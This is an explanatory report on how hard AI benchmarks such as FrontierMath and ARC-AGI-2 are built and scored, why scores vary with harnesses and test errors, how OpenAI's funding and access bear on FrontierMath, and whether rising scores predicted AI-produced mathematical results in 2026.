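# FrontierMath, GDPval and ARC-AGI-2: what hard AI benchmarks measure, what happens when developers train for them, and whether scores track usefulness

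## What is a capability benchmark, and what could "usefulness" mean?

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Nearly all the models compared today are large language models, which learn to write by training on huge quantities of text and can now also run programs, browse the web and edit files. Developers announce new models with tables of benchmark scores, and buyers and regulators read the resulting rankings. Benchmarks influenced AI research before large language models existed. John Pavlus recounts in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) that the most advanced speech-recognition systems did no better than crude statistical methods on a US military benchmark in 1987, which contributed to a loss of interest and funding. In 2012, a neural network's win on ImageNet, a test of image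 classification, revived interest.

A benchmark score measures how well a model did on one set of tasks. Readers usually want to know something broader, such as whether the model can reason, do mathematics, or take over part of someone's job. Drawing any of those conclusions from the score takes several inferences, each of which can be wrong.

### How a benchmark run works

GPQA Diamond, for example, is a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions that experts wrote to be hard even for scientists from other fields. Each question is an *item*. The evaluator's software puts the item into a prompt, the text that tells the model what to do, and sends it to the model, which returns an answer. A *grader*, here a few lines of code that look for the chosen letter, marks the answer right or wrong. The *score* is the share of items the model got right.

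The *harness*, or *scaffold*, is the software around the model. It includes the prompts, any tools the model may use, and limits on time and tokens (the word fragments that models process and produce). Multiple-choice tests need only a simple harness. In an agentic test, the model takes many actions in a row, such as repairing a program and then running it to check the repair. The harness for such a test determines what information the model receives and retains, and which actions it can take. *Reasoning effort* is a setting that controls how much computation a model uses on a task before it answers.

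Grading is also harder on such tests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript of a run, meaning everything the model wrote and did, from the outcome. An agent asked to book a flight may report success, but the outcome is whether the booking database contains a reservation. Coding tests usually run automatic checks on the model's program. Where no program can check the answer, evaluators use human experts or a second language model as the grader, and their choice of grader can change the score.

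### Why two scores for one model differ

Some of the difference is due to chance. With 198 items and a true success rate of 77%, the standard error of a score is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 percentage points, so results a few points apart may not reflect a real difference. Epoch AI, which runs many benchmarks independently of the developers, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss model with different prompts and sampling settings. *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that the model's average score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread the researchers could not distinguish from noise.

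Other differences in scores are real but have little to do with ability. Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, averaged 15% in Epoch AI's runs of GPQA Diamond, where blind guessing among four options would earn 25%. It often failed to write its answer in the required format, and those answers got no points. Anthropic reported 65% on the same test for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to settings but could not identify which ones, because evaluators often don't publish their prompts and settings.

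The harness matters more on agentic tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, switching the harness changed the score by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. Computing resources also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, in which only the resources available to each task changed. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the tightest ones. This was partly because fewer runs crashed, but the model could also use methods that needed more resources, such as installing large software packages that would have exhausted the memory under tighter limits. Anthropic advises doubting any lead under 3 points unless the setups match.

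A far larger gap appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with an alternative. In the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward from move to move. The alternative uses features OpenAI built for its own products, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense the record when it grows too long. Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the score from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness, while scores in the alternative stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting.

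*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the harness's role. OpenAI had turned on the same two features for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The comparison is rough because Sol played the public games and Astra played a semi-private set, but the harness cannot be the whole reason Astra reached 99.9% when Sol reached only 38.3% with the same features.

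A score therefore describes a model in a particular harness at a particular effort setting, and evaluators have good reasons to choose these differently. A standard harness makes models comparable, while the developer's own is closer to what customers use. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. Epoch AI takes each model's highest score across settings for its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale of model capability estimated from many benchmarks. There is no settled convention, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency's early 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

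### Whether the test measures the right thing

A test can give perfectly repeatable scores and still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability people say it measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) judge GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to be a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. A claim that it measures logical reasoning in general needs further argument, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

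Arguments of that kind are often missing. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024, and 29 experts read the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The 53.4% is, if anything, too high, since it includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. All the percentages are somewhat uncertain because reviewers coding the same papers agreed moderately (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, so it describes academic practice better than that of AI developers.

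*Contamination* is the presence of test items, their answers or close copies in a model's training data. A model that has seen an answer in training may recall it instead of working it out. This can happen by accident, because developers train on much of the public web, where popular tests spread. The usual defence is a *private set* of items that the test's makers withhold from the public, and ideally from developers, so that nobody can train on them. Bean and colleagues also describe a slower process that secrecy does not stop, in which researchers keep whatever methods raise scores on a popular test until the methods fit the test. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once people are rewarded for raising it.

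*Saturation* is the state in which the best models score so near the maximum that a test no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks for saturation. For each one, it divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the gap's standard error to get a ratio R, then computed an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top scores converge. Twenty-nine of the 60 reached 0.7 or more, which the paper classes as high or very high saturation. The share at that level was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five, but the difference was not statistically significant.

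The "nearly half" figure depends on two choices in the method. First, the index measures only how close the top scores are, so a test on which the five best models all score 20% would count as saturated despite leaving plenty of room for improvement. (Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and concede that it is hard to distinguish from saturation in practice.) Second, they calculate the standard error as if a test of *n* items had only √*n*, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth 85% on a test of 198 items, using √198, or about 14, gives an index of 0.85, which is high saturation. Using all 198 gives 0.10, which is low. When Akhtar and colleagues reran their analysis with full item counts, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same category, so the ranking is more robust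 than the count of saturated benchmarks. Their finding that private test sets gave no protection is weak evidence because it rests on only four private benchmarks.

Models with the same score are not interchangeable either. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that leading models with similar accuracy disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions in two widely used exams.

### The turn to harder tests

Developers turned to harder tests after 2024 because models were saturating the old ones, meaning that they scored close to the maximum. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, describes two earlier waves of saturation, the first when models of about GPT-4's level saturated the simpler question-answering tests. He says the second came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and which saturated several mathematics tests soon after the first such model,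 OpenAI's o1, came out in late 2024. GPQA, which dates from the end of 2023, counts as a success because models took two years to saturate it. Much of the public argument about AI progress has since centered on three of the harder tests. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, up to research level, with answers that a computer can check. ARC-AGI-2 is ARC Prize's set of visual puzzles that require the solver to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. GDPval is OpenAI's test of professional work products, such as reports and spreadsheets, in which experts compare a model's work with a human professional's.

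Two of the three benchmarks have little room left for higher scores. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of that model, OpenAI reported a score of 98% on version 2 of FrontierMath's hardest tier. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2 in competition results from 4 December 2026. The previous year's winning score was 24%. Burnham thinks a benchmark is still informative when models have nearly maxed it out, because it shows that they can now do that kind of task. How much else they can do remains an open question.

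### Four meanings of usefulness

Someone who says that a better score means a more useful model may mean any of four things. The model may do better on other tests. It may produce acceptable work on real tasks, meaning work that a client or employer would take. It may give people *uplift*, a change in what they accomplish with the AI system compared with working without it. Or it may raise economic output, the value of what firms and whole countries produce. The last three are *external criteria*, outcomes outside the tests that one can check a score against.

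Success on other tests is the easiest of these to study, because the data are public. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that scores on twelve benchmarks, four of them proxies for paid professional or agentic work, tend to rise together. Zhu rightly excluded economic impact from the study, because tests share features that jobs do not: complete instructions, a definite end, and a standard of correctness set in advance. A model can improve on all the tests at once by getting better at what they share. In Tom Adamczewski's benchmark MirrorCode, for example, a model must reproduce an existing program without seeing its code. Models got further than he had expected, but he notes that the model knows precisely what the program has to do. Employees rarely get such precise instructions, and finding out what the client wants may be most of their work.

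Showing that a model produces acceptable work does not establish uplift, which is the difference between working with the model and working without it. Suppose a task takes a person T minutes, checking the model's attempt takes c minutes, and the attempt is acceptable with probability p. If it fails, the person does the task from scratch. The average time with the model is then c + (1 − p)T, which is less than T only if c is less than pT. For an hour-long task and a model that succeeds 60% of the time, ten minutes of checking brings the average down to 34 minutes. Forty minutes of checking raises it to 64, which is longer than working alone, even though the model is just as good. This calculation assumes that the person catches every failure. Conversely, a model that never completes the whole task may still save hours by drafting a section or spotting an error.

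How much uplift adds to economic output depends on everything else that a firm does. If AI halves the time needed for tasks that fill a quarter of the working week, it saves an eighth of the week. The saved time becomes extra output only if the colleagues who must approve the work can keep up and customers want more of it, and the cost of the model has to be subtracted from the gain. Some uplift cancels out. For example, when every applicant for a job writes a better cover letter, the employer still hires one person. Output can also grow for reasons unrelated to uplift, such as a boom in building data centres, so growth alone is not evidence that people accomplish more with AI.

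## What does FrontierMath measure, and did success on it lead to new mathematics?

Proving something that nobody had proved before is a clear sign of success in mathematics outside the tests. FrontierMath requires less, because the people who wrote its problems already know the answers. Few other fields allow benchmark scores to be compared with such an easily defined outcome. Between November 2024 and September 2026, the best models went from answering almost none of FrontierMath's problems correctly to answering nearly all of them, and towards the end of that period AI systems began to settle well-known open problems.

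### How the problems work

Older mathematics tests were close to saturation when *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced a new one. Top models already scored above 90% on GSM8K and on MATH, a collection of competition problems. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the new problems, which had to be original and unpublished so that models would not have seen them in training. A program had to be able to check each answer, which could be a whole number, a matrix or a symbolic expression. Reviewers wanted a solver to have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics, so many answers are very large numbers or complicated objects.

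These conditions limit what the test can measure. Mathematicians mostly publish proofs, and an ordinary program cannot mark a proof written in prose. FrontierMath's problem writers therefore had to turn their mathematics into questions with one computable answer. A model gets full credit for that answer however it finds it, and some models use methods the problem's writer did not intend. Epoch AI reports in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* that GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of the hardest problems after apparently finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's writer, that let it skip much of the work. Epoch AI accepts this kind of search because looking up papers is part of research and the problems themselves are not online, as it explains in *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Jay Pantone of Marquette University wrote the last of the hardest problems to be solved. He said earlier models had looked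 for numerical shortcuts, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

The problems come in four tiers of difficulty. Tier 1 is about as hard as olympiad or difficult undergraduate problems, Tier 2 needs graduate-level knowledge, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory problems of an early doctoral student. These three tiers had 300 problems. In mid-2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, which has 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each author did a few weeks of research and turned the result into one question with a checkable answer.

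### One problem, and how Epoch AI marks it

The first public example in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* concerns remainders. Dividing successive powers of 2 by 7 leaves remainders of 2, 4 and 1, which then repeat. The number of steps needed to reach 1, here three, is the *order* of 2 modulo 7. The order of 3 modulo 7 is six, because its powers leave remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. The task is, in effect, to find the share of all primes for which the order of 2 is larger than the order of 3. Formally, this share is the limit of a series of approximations. The required answer is the whole-number part of one million times the share, which is 367,707.

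Counting over a million primes settles only about three of the six digits, because the count has a random error of roughly 0.48/√1,000,000, or 0.0005. A theoretical shortcut that treats 2 and 3 as two unrelated random numbers also gives the wrong answer. Under that assumption, neither order tends to be larger, and calculating how often the two tie gives a share of about 0.363. The true share is higher because a prime's remainders on division by small numbers determine whether 2 and 3 have square roots modulo that prime, and this links the two orders. A solver has to know about the link and correct for it exactly, but does not have to prove that the correction is complete, though a journal would require that proof.

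*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes how Epoch AI tests and scores models. The model can reason at length and run Python programs for up to 30 seconds each. It submits a Python function called answer(), which takes no input and returns the result. For the problem about orders, a single line returning 367707 would be enough. A correct result earns one point and anything else earns zero, so there is no penalty for guessing. Each attempt has a hard limit of 1,000,000 tokens, including those the model reads, and the testing software forces the model to submit once it reaches 660,000. Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025, after seeing more and more models run out. Differences between scores from before and after that change therefore partly reflect how long the models could work.

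### What people score

For *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, Epoch AI held a competition at MIT with about forty strong undergraduates and subject experts, split into eight teams. Each team had 4.5 hours to solve 23 problems, with internet access but no generative AI. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and the eight teams combined solved 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model on FrontierMath at the time, solved five problems (22%), all of which at least one team had also solved.

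Both human figures are hard to interpret. No team had experts in all four of the advanced subjects, which lowers the average, while the combined figure gives people eight tries to the model's one. Tier 3 problems also made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of the full set. Reweighting the results to match the full set raises the human range to 30–52%. But the same reweighting gives o4-mini 37%, compared with its actual 19% on the full set, so the competition's easier problems were probably easier than their tier suggests. Contestants also had little time. Survey respondents spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while the people who write such problems expect experts to need hours or days. The competition had no Tier 4 problems, so it gives no human figure for the tier whose scores people now quote most often.

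### From under 2% to one problem short of full marks

None of the six models that Epoch AI tested in November 2024 solved more than 2% of the FrontierMath problems. In December OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, with a score of about 25%. Epoch AI tested o3 the following April and got about 10%, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*. OpenAI said it had tuned o3 for speed. Epoch AI suggests in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that OpenAI may also have used a more powerful harness, allowed more computation, or run a different set of problems (an earlier version had 180, while Epoch AI's private set had 290). Both scores can be accurate, but 25% was a misleading guide to what customers could get from o3.

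On Tier 4 the climb started later and went faster.

| Date | Model | Version | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | v1 | about 5% | 量子位 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | v1, 48 private problems | 13% | Epoch AI |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | v1, 48 private problems | 38% | Epoch AI |
| By September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | v2, 41 private problems | 83.0% | 量子位 |
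| By September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | v2, 41 private problems | 90.2% | 量子位 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | v2, 41 private problems | 97.6% | OpenAI, via 量子位 |

Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated that September because AI had solved every problem at least once. The count covers all runs of all models, so a single model may not have solved every problem in one run. Astra's score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems.

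Each of the 41 problems is worth 2.4 points. If a model's true success rate is 88%, its score has a standard error of √(0.88 × 0.12 / 41), or about 5 points, so Fable 5's three-problem lead over Sol is not reliable evidence that it is the better model. Astra's 40 out of 41 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 87%. Technical faults can matter as much as ability here. In Epoch AI's run of Gemini 3 Pro on the first version, three Tier 4 problems counted as wrong because the connection to Google's model kept failing, which may have lowered its score by up to 6 points. The rise from 5% to above 90% is far too large to be explained by sampling error or technical faults, but they could explain the order of the leading models in late 2026.

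### Errors in the test

Some of that rise came from repairs to the test. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues had a random sample of problems reviewed a second time and estimated that about 1 in 20 had errors, a rate they compared to that of other major benchmarks. There were early signs that their estimate was too low. The LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed out that the published statement of the problem about orders, the first public example, contained a meaningless formula, and the problem's author confirmed it.

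In 2026, OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than it expected while testing its models, according to 量子位. Epoch AI began an audit in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged suspect problems for mathematicians to check. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that by May the models had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems, and that Epoch AI thought most of the flags were valid. On 12 June Epoch AI released version 2, which corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. The changes affected 43% of problems in Tiers 1–3 and 38% in Tier 4, where 12 of the 50 problems were corrected and seven removed.

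Given the audit, an earlier estimate of how much of FrontierMath models could solve may have reflected errors in the benchmark as much as the limits of the models. In October 2025 Greg Burnham ran GPT-5 on the problems many times, then drew ten it had never solved and gave it 100 more tries at each. It solved none. Across all the runs Epoch AI had collected, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once, and in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* Burnham put the likely ceiling for models of the day below 70%. If about a third of the problems were fatally flawed, a perfect mathematician might also have scored close to 70%. The comparison is inexact because models sometimes gave the expected answer to a badly stated problem, as several did on one of the public examples.

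Faulty problems probably affected the models' scores more than their ranking, since a wrong answer key takes the same point from every model that solves the problem. One exception came to light in January 2026, when Epoch AI found a fault in the grader for a Tier 4 problem and re-marked old answers. All five entries found to have solved it were versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, so the fault had lowered only OpenAI's scores, by 2 points.

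### OpenAI's money and access

OpenAI commissioned, paid for and owns the original 300 problems, but Epoch AI did not say so when it announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that its contract required OpenAI's permission for any public disclosure. It had asked for permission before the announcement and received it shortly before OpenAI presented o3. Even then, it did not explain who owned the problems or could see them. The contract did not prevent Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many did not know. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that Besiroglu conceded Epoch AI "should have pushed harder" for transparency.

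OpenAI has the statements of all 300 original problems and the solutions to all but about 50. Epoch AI holds back the remaining solutions so that it can test models on problems whose answers no developer has. In the first version of Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI kept the other 20. According to Besiroglu, OpenAI agreed verbally not to train on any of this material. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* would have preferred a written promise, because breaking a binding commitment carries more legal risk than breaking a "fuzzy verbal agreement". A developer could also benefit from the problems without training on them, for instance by using its scores to choose between training methods.

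The problems that Epoch AI held back provide a partial check on whether OpenAI's models memorised answers. If they did, they should do worse on those problems than on the ones whose solutions OpenAI has. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems with solutions known to OpenAI and 42% of the others. In Tier 4 the pattern reversed, and the model solved 7 of the 28 problems OpenAI has (25%) and 11 of the 20 OpenAI had never seen (55%). Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. An exact test on the Tier 4 counts gives a p-value of about 0.07.

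This makes wholesale memorising unlikely, at least for that model. A smaller advantage could go unnoticed, because solutions were held back for only 53 problems in Tiers 1–3, and with so few problems a gap must reach roughly 15 points to stand out from chance. OpenAI also has the questions for those 53 problems, so the comparison can't show whether seeing the questions helped. The Tier 4 comparison is less affected by this problem, and it shows no sign that OpenAI's access helped.

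### Tests on questions nobody has answered

In January 2026 Epoch AI started FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of questions that professional mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to answer. Because the problems are unsolved, no developer can have the answer key. For each one, Epoch AI commissions a *verifier*, a program that can check whether a proposed solution is correct. For example, one problem asks for a certain kind of curve. Nobody has found one, but a program can check a candidate. Epoch AI owns the collection and sells access to the verifiers to help pay for more problems. OpenAI is the only buyer so far, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page for the collection.

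The method excludes most open problems, because they require a proof of a general statement and so give a verifier no object to inspect. Epoch AI concedes in its *FrontierMath* design notes that the collection leans towards concrete problems and may miss "theory building". Some problems may have no solution of the required kind. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. It retires each problem once someone solves it, so it publishes no percentage scores.

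The first success on Open Problems showed that one failed run is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. Epoch AI tried GPT-5.4 Pro on the collection when the model came out, and it solved nothing. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price then used the same model to get a solution to one of the problems. Epoch AI reported in *First AI solution on FrontierMath* that it rated this problem "moderately interesting", that the problem's contributor offered the pair co-authorship of any resulting paper, and that three other models could then solve it at least some of the time in Epoch AI's own harness. Models from more than one company therefore had the ability before Barreto and Price got the solution.

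A second collection, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), avoids the need for verifiers. It consists of 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, posed or popularised, and that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them on the condition that a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The model works alone and offline, with a library of older papers, and gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

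GPT-6 Astra, in a version OpenAI had not yet released, resolved two of the 68 conjectures. Two earlier OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's, Claude Fable 5 and its successor 5.1, resolved none. Astra's run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets, which brought the total cost to over $220,000. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five conjectures. It solved two of them every time, in six and four attempts respectively, and two others once in three attempts each. It tried most of the remaining conjectures two to five times each, 172 attempts in all, without success.

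Problem 1, the oldest of the five, dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same total. The powers of 2 are the standard example, since every selection from 1, 2, 4 and 8 has a different total. Erdős conjectured that in such a set of *n* numbers, the largest is never smaller than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best earlier construction, the largest was about 0.22 of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ. Its first disproof does not count towards the benchmark score because it cost $405, which was over the limit. Epoch AI had metered the run at another model's prices, which were about half of Astra's, and excluded the result after finding the error.

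Requiring a Lean proof lowers scores. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, another Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model had resolved in May. The written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the written proof could cite. A model could find a correct argument for one of the 68 conjectures and still run out of money before finishing the Lean proof.

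Models do much better on research problems of more ordinary difficulty. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, collects results that its contributors have proved but not yet published, so the problems are new to the models and certain to have a solution. In its October 2026 round, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems 24 hours to solve ten problems with known proofs of at most 12 pages, and thirty experts graded the written answers. Astra on its own solved seven, for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, a system academics built around Astra, solved nine for $1,888. The cost and success rate were very different from those on Bloom's list, even though the underlying model was the same and the attempts took place in the same season.

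### The announced proofs

Since May 2026, AI companies and their users have announced mathematical advances that go well beyond these test results. OpenAI announced its resolution of the unit distance conjecture on 20 May. In July Levent Alpöge presented a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous question about when a system of polynomial equations can be inverted, and credited Claude Fable 5 with finding it. On 1 August OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems. In October its models proved the 1991 local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). That proof also settles two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

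Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, objected at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that success rates can't be calculated from announcements alone, because companies report successes and keep quiet about failures. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much they spent. Outsiders also don't know how much human mathematicians guided the work, and it can be hard to tell how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody has tested the different models on the same problems under the same conditions, so we can't tell when models first became able to solve such problems.

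*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any earlier year was four. Because the ranking depends on mentions in papers, companies cannot improve the count by picking obscure problems.

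Astra solved only two of the 68 problems partly because of how they were selected. Bloom drew up his list in August 2026 from problems that were still open after people had been trying AI systems on Erdős's problems for well over a year. By his rough estimate, AI had already solved three to five problems of comparable standing, which the list therefore excluded. The other reason is that the two counts reflect different amounts of effort. Epoch AI's score describes one model making one unaided attempt at $300 and writing out a formal proof, while djbinder's count includes results anyone obtained with any model, at any cost, over half a year. The Erdős score comes closer to what a mathematician with a modest grant could expect from a single attempt, and the count of 32 describes what happened across mathematics as a whole, but neither number is the chance that AI will solve a given open problem.

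### Did the scores predict it?

FrontierMath scores were a better early sign of new mathematical results than most people's judgement. After seeing some of the original problems in 2024, Tao thought AI might take several years to solve the hardest. Epoch AI wrote beside its Tier 4 samples that AI might not solve some problems for decades, but models had solved all of them 14 months after the tier's launch. Anyone who had followed the scores as they rose from 5% to 13% to 38% would have expected important new results sooner. The score on problems with known answers rose steeply in the first half of 2026, and models began solving the major open problems in May.

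The score was much less useful for predicting which open problems a model could solve. GPT-5.4 Pro solved an open problem when its Tier 4 score was 38%, on a version of the test that contained many errors. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% on the corrected version and resolved none of Bloom's 68 conjectures, but it found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. No threshold score separates models that can do new mathematics from models that cannot. Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures and the other models resolved none, but this is weak evidence by itself because such a small difference could easily arise by chance. Astra solved the same two problems repeatedly, which shows that it can solve them reliably, but Epoch AI did not give the other models repeated attempts.

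The evidence also doesn't show that progress on FrontierMath caused the new theorems. The same models were improving on many other tests at the time, and better training would have raised all of these together, although Astra leads in mathematics and not in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how OpenAI and its rivals trained their models and what they spent on each proof. If OpenAI tried a thousand problems at $100,000 each before publishing ten solutions, its model is a very different research tool from one that solved ten out of twelve for the price of a laptop. Outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

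The announcement dates also don't reliably show when models became able to solve these problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable have since reproduced one of the ten results of 1 August in their ordinary chat interfaces. Once people know that a model can solve a problem, they try it on other models, and some succeed. How soon a theorem is proved therefore depends partly on when someone thinks to ask a model to prove it, which no benchmark score measures.

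How often mathematicians report using AI is evidence that doesn't depend on famous problems. Tara Abrishami's analysis in Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in April 2026. By August, 25% did, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI. Part of the increase may have come from authors who already used AI but began to feel they should mention it. Some acknowledgements may also refer only to help with wording, since three-quarters of the August preprints that acknowledged AI did not credit it with a substantial contribution to the research.

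### The Fields medallists' objection

On 11 September 2026, the day before 量子位 reported that the last Tier 4 problem had been solved, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration against using famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao and colleagues accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solutions are only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want, and that the companies' race for solutions harms the field. This is Goodhart's law applied to a whole discipline. Solving a famous conjecture was a good goal as long as nobody could do it without developing new ideas that others could then use.

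Some of the test evidence supports them. First Proof's reviewers found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten answers and judged the exposition generally weak. Adamczewski and Bloom also point out that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, whereas in much of mathematics finding the right question is harder. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it "often much more difficult" to discover the statements of crucial lemmas than to prove them.

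A machine's solution can still lead to human understanding. Astra disproved problem 1 by constructing a sequence of matrices with particular properties. Lean confirms that the disproof is correct but does not make it easier to follow. While trying to understand it, Bloom restated the argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which he found more natural. He has published a sketch for other mathematicians to use until someone writes a full paper.

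## What does ARC-AGI-2 measure?

ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles that require no language or specialist knowledge, unlike FrontierMath problems, which are hard even for specialists. Members of the public who solve a puzzle typically take two or three minutes. François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the format in 2019, wanted to test whether a solver can work out something new instead of recalling what it has learned.

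### The puzzles

Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must then apply that rule to a new grid, or occasionally several. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver gets two attempts at each new grid, and an attempt succeeds only if every cell is correct.

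In the public puzzle e3721c99, coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes act as a legend. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) explains that each rectangle gives the colour for other shapes with the same number of holes. If the legend has a red rectangle with one hole and a blue one with two, for example, any other shape with two holes has to become blue, whatever its size or outline. The solver isn't told to count holes, and the colour code applies only to this puzzle. Other puzzles combine several rules. In 898e7135, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole of the same shape.

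People see these grids as pictures, but language models usually receive them as lists of numbers in which each number stands for a colour. A model may therefore fail because it cannot make out the shapes, even if it could have reasoned about them.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

The theory behind the puzzles comes from Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". If two people start with similar knowledge, and one learns to win a card game after three hands and the other after three hundred, they end up with the same skill, but the first learned it more efficiently. A developer can give a machine almost any skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or practice, so Chollet argues that a test of intelligence has to account for both.

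The only prior knowledge needed to solve ARC puzzles is what psychologists call *core knowledge*, which children typically acquire before age four. It includes the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, along with simple counting and basic geometry, such as symmetry and the difference between inside and outside.

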